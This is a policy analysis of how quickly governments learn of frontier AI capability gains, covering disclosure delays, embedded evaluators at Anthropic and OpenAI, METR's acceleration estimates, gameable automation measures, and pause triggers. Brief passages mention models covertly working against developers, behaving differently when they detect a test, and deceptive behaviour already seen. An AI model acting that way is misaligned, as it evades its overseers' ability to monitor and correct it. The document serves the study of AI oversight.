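Their earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked at 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, the media 13 per cent, industry regulators 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, 7 per cent. Smaller frauds show a similar pattern. In a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which mostly covers employees who steal from their employers, 43 per cent of cases surfaced through tips, and a typical fraud had run for 12 months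 before anyone caught it.

### Rules that brought news out sooner

Few studies measure whether a reporting rule shortened delays, so the evidence here is mostly a matter of cases and comparisons.

Aviation's confidential near-miss reporting is the best-known success. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA responded with a reporting system for the whole industry, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

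Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA removes the names and circulates warnings. The FAA agrees not to fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. The scheme works because it removes the main reason for staying silent. It would be harder to copy for AI because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a report with the company's name removed would often still identify it. Developers also worry about rivals as much as regulators. Moran's bill, which covers near misses and limits how officials may use the reports, borrows part of the idea.

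Financial rewards seem to persuade some employees to report fraud they would otherwise keep quiet about. In American health care, people who know of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere, though this comparison doesn't show that the frauds came out earlier. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up but doesn't offer them a financial reward.

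Two settlements changed what companies had to disclose. For up to three years, GM's 2014 agreement with NHTSA required it to report safety issues it was still considering, so it could no longer delay disclosure by putting off a decision. GM issued far more recalls than usual that year, although lawsuits and public anger were also pushing it to do so. Volkswagen's settlement with EPA required cars in ordinary use to be tested with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating on emissions tests. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to check how models behave during real work inside the company, where signs of a test are less likely to affect their behavior.

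### What the comparison misses

The five cases are a poor sample of how regulation usually works, because people remember them for their long delays and great harm. NHTSA says it has influenced the recall of nearly 9 million vehicles a year since 2000, and few of those recalls led to a criminal charge. The typical delay in reporting a car defect must be much shorter than GM's. The sample also omits frauds that nobody has found, which biases it in the opposite direction because their delays have not ended. Nobody can say which bias is larger, so an average of the five cases would mean very little.

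A company has strong reason to play down a defect, which costs money to fix and brings lawsuits. But an AI developer often wants to publicise a capability gain, so its motives resemble DuPont's only when the gain might alarm regulators or help rivals.

But most of the ways these secrets came out are not available for an internal AI model. Bilott and the expert who took apart GM's switches both worked for people who had been harmed, or feared they had been. The West Virginia researchers could drive the cars they suspected. An unused ability has not harmed anyone, and people outside the company cannot test an unreleased model on their own.

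OpenAI's 83-day delay over the Medicare breach was much shorter than the delays in any of these cases. But if the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 89 days, it would grow more than a hundredfold during a 20-month delay like GM's, and the model that the company had kept quiet about would be several generations old.

The small number of AI companies is an advantage for governments. NHTSA's defects office had 41 people to cover every make of car on the road. With the same staff, an office monitoring six AI developers could assign almost seven people to each, if it could hire people who understood the technology.

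## Continuous access and early measures of automated AI research

Officials receive quarterly summaries only on set dates and incident reports only after an accident. In the autumn of 2026, companies and lawmakers turned to ideas that could shorten the wait. One is to place outside evaluators inside the companies for months at a time. Another is to track a few measures of how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI itself.

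### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The first step he proposed was to embed independent evaluators in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

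Anthropic began providing continuous access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

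METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can still publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four evaluators work on narrower terms.

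| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run, but has a narrower scope than it had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
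| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no publishing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator without Slack access would have missed the thread that revealed the model's sudden success in mathematics. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that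 the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it, even in a conversation OpenAI allows, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

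A bigger limitation for a government worried about sudden gains is that all four groups are looking mainly at how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company controls them. None is responsible for measuring how fast the models are improving, so an evaluator might notice a leap in research ability only in passing.

People on site also need time to understand what they see. The three METR and Redwood Research researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one researcher described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

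### Who pays the evaluators, and whom they may tell

METR takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, though companies give it free access to models and computing credit. Donors fund it, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Transluce is also working unpaid, while OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

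Goodfire is the hardest to call independent. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, though he cites a report that it rejected an OpenAI takeover offer worth more than $5 billion.

Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which could invite a more lenient evaluator next time.

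These arrangements mostly leave out governments. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce may take complaints there. The published terms don't mention government officials. Since Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, the public report will leave out the models that a government is least likely to know about. Anthropic compares its approach to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but METR, unlike those inspectors, doesn't answer to a regulator. Allowing evaluators to brief CAISI or UK AISI in confidence would be a small step for the companies, since they already let both bodies test some unreleased models.

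### What METR found at Anthropic

Before its staff moved in, METR had already tried a form of deep access, studying from mid-August to late October whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models and data on training compute and efficiency, and on spending on AI agents. It also allowed about 15 staff interviews, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

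METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

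Outsiders could have seen only some of this. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Mowshowitz had always doubted the view that released models showed a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he accepts that it was defensible without the internal data. Anthropic finished training three of those internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

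The published report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This argument is weaker for withholding the evidence from officials, who could read the full text, about 100 pages, in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full text.

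The same exercise exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

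An official who relied on published documents would have learned of that possibility on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. With a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon would have grown about 2.4-fold over those 113 days. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, it would have grown nearly sixfold. The public was therefore about 16 weeks behind, even with a willing company and a capable evaluator that had very good access.

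### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee those teams. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. By early December, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies had set a deadline of the end of 2026 for creating the teams and hiring the auditors. The committee, which will also judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord, should meet by 31 January 2027.

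OpenAI counts its four evaluators towards this commitment. If those evaluators are enough, a company could satisfy the accord with auditors who never measure a capability gain. The commitments that iDNES.cz lists also don't require anyone to tell the government what an auditor finds.

State law will bring more formal audits, but slowly. Illinois's begin in 2028, and California's registry of auditors should make it easier to find a qualified one but won't put an auditor inside a company. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes yearly audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. With yearly audits, a capability gain at a random moment would come six months before the next audit on average. At an 89-day doubling time, the time horizon would grow about fourfold in those six months. Such audits are better suited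 to checking whether a company has working controls than to alerting officials to a sudden gain.

### Measures that might warn of a jump

Evaluators need measures, preferably ones that change before AI progress speeds up. Alan Chan and other researchers have proposed tracking how much research spending goes to computing instead of people, and how researchers divide their time. The table compares seven measures that companies or researchers have used or suggested.

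| Measure | Who computes it | How a company could game it | How much warning it might give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | The developer | Change the task categories, or call work human-led because a person approved it | Months, if the share rises steadily |
| Share of long tasks that need human help | The developer | Choose easier tasks, or count only major interventions | Months, for the kinds of task it tests |
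| Computing power that internal models use | The developer, from its accounts | Relabel research jobs as something else | Possibly weeks or months, since AI researchers need chips before they produce results |
| Speed-up on a fixed task, such as making a small training program run faster | The developer, or any tester with the model | Train the model on the task, or test a weaker version | Potentially the most, because it can show an ability before staff rely on it |
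| Share of AI-written code that people review | The developer, from its code records | Approve changes without reading them | Little about speed; it warns that oversight is weakening |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | The developer | Choose whom to ask and how to word the question | Little, because the answers are unreliable |
| Growth in benchmark scores | Outsiders for public models, the developer for internal ones | Pick favourable benchmarks, or delay testing | None; it shows an acceleration that has already begun |

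Anthropic's figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" has changed the most, rising from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. "Leads" includes work that people supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company published the August figure on 17 September, much sooner than a quarterly summary would have reached California.

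A six-month rise from 1 to 26 per cent is hard to project. If the rise continued in a straight line, the share would reach 50 per cent in about February 2027 and 90 per cent near the end of that year. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it would have passed 50 per cent in late October 2026 and would reach 90 per cent in about February 2027. Benjamin Todd, in an extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly near full automation by the end of the year. An official can't tell from only two readings which curve applies, but monthly readings would settle it fairly quickly.

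OpenAI uses its own measures, so its numbers can't be compared with Anthropic's. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article by the news site Help Net Security. A sharp fall in that proportion would be a reason for a regulator to contact OpenAI. So would another rise like the 100-fold increase in the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for internal coding models, although companies also use more computing power when it gets cheaper or when staff use it carelessly.

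Surveys of staff have a poor record. Anthropic employees using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR's estimate for the company as a whole was about 2. Both could be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the job. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, research would go about twice as fast overall:

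1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

Even infinitely fast help with that 55 per cent would raise the figure only to about 2.2. Readers of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, on Anthropic's coding output made a similar point, that a company able to test ideas more easily may still find good ones no more often than before. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that it gave little information about the overall level of risk.

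Companies may want to inflate their automation scores to impress investors or understate them to keep regulators calm. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was doing its review. Outside checks therefore matter even when a company seems to be boasting. Fixed tasks are the easiest for outsiders to repeat, but developers quickly learn to do well on them, so testers would have to keep some secret.

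The benchmark row gives the least warning because its results arrive so late. METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025 and published its finding 13 months after that date. Part of the wait was justified, because a few months of data can't distinguish a new trend from luck and because METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

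### Proposals on self-improving AI

In its June blueprint, OpenAI wrote that policymakers had limited visibility into progress towards recursive self-improvement. It proposed that developers share suitable measurements with CAISI, and that assessors certified by CAISI check them periodically and send CAISI their findings. That would give officials information that the embedded evaluators' contracts don't provide. But developers would have a say in which measurements were suitable, and CAISI would first need a method for assessing the measurements and enough staff to do it.

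In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure framework that would make companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta reported. The framework would need common definitions to be useful, because Anthropic's 26 per cent figure and OpenAI's task results can't be added up or compared.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to go much further with his planned Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled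 safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties. Stan relied on a summary that Khanna gave CNBC in late September, before the bill's text was available.

Licensing would require a company to tell the government about a model before training it. The ban on self-improving models is harder to apply because AI already does part of the work of improving AI at Anthropic and OpenAI, and no obvious line separates a researcher who relies heavily on AI from a model that improves itself. If the line were a percentage on a company's own index, the company would be measuring its own compliance with the law.

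The proposal for auditors doesn't depend on the ban, so Congress could adopt it alone. Anthropic's draft bill already contains a weaker version, which requires outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about imminent dangers. If they also had to report a sharp rise in automated research, the government would learn of the capability gain it has most reason to fear, and would hear it from people who had seen the evidence before the company redacted it.

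## Whether earlier disclosure would leave governments time to act

Once officials understand a capability gain, they still have to do something about it, such as ordering a company to stop using a model or helping hospitals defend their networks. The reaction delay, g, runs from their understanding of the gain to the moment when their action takes effect. Officials act in time only if

r + d + a + g < W

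Here r, d and a are the recognition, disclosure and assessment delays. W is the time from the first recognisable gain to the point where intervention no longer works, perhaps because thieves have copied the model or because AI is improving itself faster than officials can issue orders. If the government learns of the gain by an outside route, the time that route takes replaces r + d.

Nobody has measured W. It differs from the length of a takeoff because a recognisable gain could come months before the takeoff begins, and intervention could stop working long before the takeoff ends.

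### A worked case

Assume that a developer takes 30 days to recognise a gain, officials take 30 days to assess it, and the government takes 60 days to react. These steps take 120 days, excluding any delay in disclosure. Quarterly reporting could add up to 90 days, for a total of 210, while a rule requiring disclosure within one day would bring the total to at most 121. Under these assumptions, the faster rule changes the outcome only if W, the time available to act after the gain occurs, is between 121 and 210 days.

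| Assumed arrangement | r | d | a | g | Total | A year available (365 days) | Six months (182 days) | One month (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly disclosure | 30 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 210 | 155 to spare | 28 late | 180 late |
| One-day disclosure | 30 | 1 | 30 | 60 | 121 | 244 to spare | 61 to spare | 91 late |
| Quarterly disclosure, faster recognition and assessment | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 170 | 195 to spare | 12 to spare | 140 late |
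| One-day disclosure, faster recognition and assessment | 10 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 81 | 284 to spare | 101 to spare | 51 late |
| All four steps fast | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 26 | 339 to spare | 156 to spare | 4 to spare |

If a year is available, officials act in time under every arrangement, and faster disclosure only gives them more time to spare. If six months are available, they can wait at most 62 days for disclosure and still act in time. The wait for a quarterly report can be as long as 90 days, and if the developer recognises the gain at a random point in the quarter, it exceeds 62 days about 31 per cent of the time. In those cases, officials would act in time under the one-day rule but not with quarterly reports.

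If officials have only one month, they are 91 days late even when disclosure takes one day. Cutting recognition and assessment to 10 days each still leaves them 51 days late, because reacting alone takes twice as long as they have.

Under quarterly disclosure, the wait for the report is the longest delay, at 90 of the 210 days. If companies reported within a day, the reaction would be the longest, at 60 of 121 days. The choice between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline would matter much less, even if those deadlines covered capability gains. The totals would be 123 and 135 days, so the shorter deadline would help only if W fell between them.

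The value of each time saving also depends on the others, so faster disclosure helps more when a government can react quickly. Suppose W lies between 30 days and three years, and every doubling within that range is equally likely, so that 30 to 60 days is as likely as 300 to 600. Officials would act in time in 46 per cent of cases with the full quarterly wait and in 61 per cent with one-day disclosure. Cutting the reaction time from 60 days to 5 would add 17 percentage points with one-day disclosure, but only 8 with quarterly disclosure.

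### How quickly governments react

A government could plausibly react in 60 days only if it already had the powers it needed. The June 2026 order that suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models relied on existing export controls and came three days after a release. The framework for voluntary hacking tests took up to about two months to set up. New York's RAISE Act will have taken about 18 months to go from first passage to taking effect. If a government took 18 months to react, the total time under one-day disclosure would be roughly 610 days, which is too long even when a year is available.

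The reaction delay also depends on the type of danger. Chan and colleagues point out that in mainly digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up defenders as much as attackers. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. If a dangerous pathogen were already spreading, an estimate of 60 days would probably be far too optimistic.

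Chan and colleagues think progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare beforehand. They suggest writing emergency plans, running war games and finding safe ways to use AI in government work.

### The case for disclosure rules

Disclosure rules look most useful if a takeoff lasts months. A work-in-progress note from Forethought on governing an intelligence explosion gives a best guess of several months to a few years, and calls a takeoff over days or weeks very unlikely. Faster disclosure can change the outcome near the short end of that range.

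Warning signs may also appear before the fastest growth. If a takeoff lasts 30 days but its signs are recognisable 150 days before it starts, W could be as long as 180 days, and one-day disclosure would leave officials 59 days to spare. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may be such a sign, though METR could report it only after 13 months.

The same signs could be almost invisible outside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how AI could accelerate inside the companies before it had much effect on the economy. Reports from the companies would then be officials' main warning. The review also describes a definition of slow takeoff that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years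 means growing by about 19 per cent a year, which finance ministries would notice.

A government also cannot use its powers on a model it doesn't know exists, a circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. Incident reports don't fully solve it, because they record a failure but include little about the normal operations that led up to it.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while they collect information and learn how to regulate. Recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure channels takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late. Winter and Bullock also expect a better-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency.

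Winter and Bullock consider the burden on companies trivial. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. Companies asked for changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. This suggests that a reporting system needs a firmer basis than an executive order if it is to last the years officials would need to learn to use it.

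### Where disclosure falls short

If a takeoff lasted only days, no reporting deadline would give governments time to act. With a week available, officials would finish 19 days late even if all four steps went quickly. Supporters of earlier disclosure can fairly reply that such a takeoff is unlikely or that warning would start earlier, but a government that did face one without warning would still have too little time.

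Knowing about a capability gain also changes little if officials lack the authority or expertise to respond. In the worked case with one-day disclosure, officials understand the gain on day 61. If they then need a new law that takes 18 months to pass, they cannot act until about day 610.

Kwon and Casper want better reporting, but accept that regulators also need credible penalties and staff who can interpret the reports. They suggest fines that rise with a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, or a bar on releases until the company's internal use complies with the rules. A bar on releases would do little to a company that doesn't plan to sell its systems.

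Reports may also go to governments that are poorly equipped to act on them. Winter and Bullock argue that the federal government should collect detailed confidential reports because state governments generally lack the capacity to handle them securely and use them. Yet the main American rules on internal use send the reports to states.

Frequent reports on small changes could also make officials miss an important one, as broad incident rules might. One-day disclosure saves 89 days in the worked case, so a backlog that lengthened assessment from 30 days to 119 would cancel the saving. Officials could reduce this risk by requiring each report to state the size of the change on a fixed measure, and then assessing the largest changes first. That would fail if the important change had little effect on the chosen measure, just as a gain in deception might barely change a programming score.

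Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, including researchers at frontier companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The fear that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17 interviews. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to "red lines" (fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response), and often said so without being asked directly. The sample is small, and the interviews probably took place in the summer of 2025, before the strongest evidence that AI was speeding up research.

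### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can react faster if it decides beforehand what it will do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a guide to promises of this kind, in which a developer must have mitigations Y in place if its model has capability X. A follow-up from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls X a tripwire. By its count, as of December 2024, three companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had relatively detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 had announced plans to write one.

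Triggers are appealing because they address what *Trust but Verify* calls an evidence dilemma. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public unprotected. A trigger lets them decide on a response now and use it only if the evidence arrives.

Companies already have rules for responding to dangerous capabilities, but they decide for themselves when those rules apply. Bengio and colleagues list frameworks in which a "Critical" rating means halting further development. OpenAI uses the same label, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its hacking abilities, two days after applying that label. The company may have been right that its safeguards were enough. But such rules are a weak substitute for government action when the company also decides when its response can end.

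Forethought's note outlines how governments could respond to the start of an intelligence explosion. Experts would define that start in advance, using guidelines that could include AI benchmarks and investment and economic data. A panel would then decide when AI had met the definition. The United States would commit beforehand to pausing frontier development for one month after that decision, and countries would use the month to negotiate treaties on AI and the new technologies it might produce. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

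The month-long pause could come too late in a very fast takeoff, because governments would need time to assemble. According to the note, if countries agreed in advance, the pause could start as soon as the threshold was crossed. Officials would assess the situation after the pause began, so assessment would no longer delay it. If recognition took 30 days, disclosure one day and ordering the pause one day, they would act on day 32, two days too late for the one-month case. If recognition took 10 days, they would act on day 12. Under such an agreement, the recognition delay would matter most.

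A pause could also lengthen W, since dangerous capabilities would arrive later if companies complied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests other ways to gain time. One is for a leading country to build a large enough lead to slow down during the fastest period, although it would struggle to make its promises credible. Another is to speed up algorithmic progress now, so that software has less room to improve when AI takes over the research. That would be risky, because it would bring the explosion forward and give governments less time to prepare.

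The participants who discussed red lines with Field and colleagues identified several problems that apply to triggers as well:

- **Specification.** As one participant put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it should capture.
- **Verification.** Another participant said that checking compliance would be "a nightmare".
- **Timing.** A trigger that goes off too early holds back useful work, and one that goes off too late is useless.

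A measurable threshold can also go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its best reasoning system. Winter and Bullock use this case to argue that an agency should set such thresholds, because it can update them faster than a legislature can.

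Computing power is easier to measure than capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a global regime for stopping dangerous AI development, and compares thresholds that could trigger it. But a threshold for training compute, like the EU's compute-based notice requirement, would miss capability gains that don't require a larger training run.

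People may also ignore a trigger when the time comes. According to *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, AI models have already done, or nearly done, things that a cautious person in 2020 might have set as a condition for pausing, such as behaving deceptively. The post concludes that companies should pause now. A sceptic could instead conclude that the imagined rule was a bad one, and one of Field and colleagues' participants expected any threshold set early to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

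A smaller response would be easier to trigger automatically. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data-centre operators and AI companies to develop ways to pause particular AI research jobs. If each alarm stopped a company's automated research for 10 days while officials investigated, two false alarms a year would take up about 5 per cent of its research time. Governments could plausibly accept that loss, but they would hesitate to halt a whole industry over an ambiguous score. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one, so the same trigger should apply to all companies.

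### Whether the window is closing

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to believe that further development was too dangerous. He imagines an international regime that bans training runs above a certain size, moves AI chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would undermine the limit. He lists 15 developments that could make this regime much harder or impossible to enforce.

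| Barnett's rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | Companies' political influence; states' refusal to allow inspections |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Chips spreading too widely to track; training across scattered sites |
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Algorithmic progress; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

The most troubling item for disclosure is the creation of a dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Barnett argues that nobody could prove to other countries that every copy had been deleted. The weights of leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. If he is right, W ends when the model has been trained, and a report on what the finished model can do will be too late, however quickly the company sends it.

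Officials would need information during training instead. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, the EU's computing notice is due by about day 16. If assessment took 10 days and reaction took 60, officials could intervene on day 86, four days before the run ended. If assessment took 30 days, they could not intervene until day 106, after the run had ended. In either case, they would know only the size of the run.

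This argument is strongest for a treaty between rivals, each of which needs proof that the other has given up a dangerous model. A government that wants one of its own companies to stop using a model doesn't need proof of deletion. The June order to Anthropic, for example, took effect while the models still existed. Barnett says that his monitoring measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less assurance. These governments could still intervene effectively for some time after training, so fast reports would still be valuable.

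Barnett also defines dangerous models broadly, including those that could substantially help to build a directly harmful successor or that somebody could modify to be directly harmful. If METR is right that AI has probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a strict reader might say that such models already exist. Most officials would probably set a higher threshold, but Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are or how to recognise one before crossing it, so he recommends acting early. That caution is sensible, but his claim is hard to test, because a government that had already lost the ability to restrain AI might see the same evidence as one that still had it.

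The measures he wants now are much milder than a halt and include tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor how people use them, and requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the related argument that without early agreements between countries to avoid secret projects, rivals may not trust each other enough to build an "Off Switch" for AI development. The paper suggests that tracking all AI chips would make a secret data centre much less likely.

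Winter and Bullock share Barnett's support for mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, but they think his larger aim, a treaty banning frontier development, is a bad idea with no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They would rather prepare governments to choose later, when the evidence is better, but Barnett doubts that governments will still be able to choose by then.

The timing condition supports Barnett's point that a government that starts building its powers after the warning will usually be too late. Winter and Bullock agree that such capacity takes years to build. But the condition can't settle whether governments should build the capacity to impose a halt, because that depends on how dangerous the models turn out to be and how much a halt would cost.
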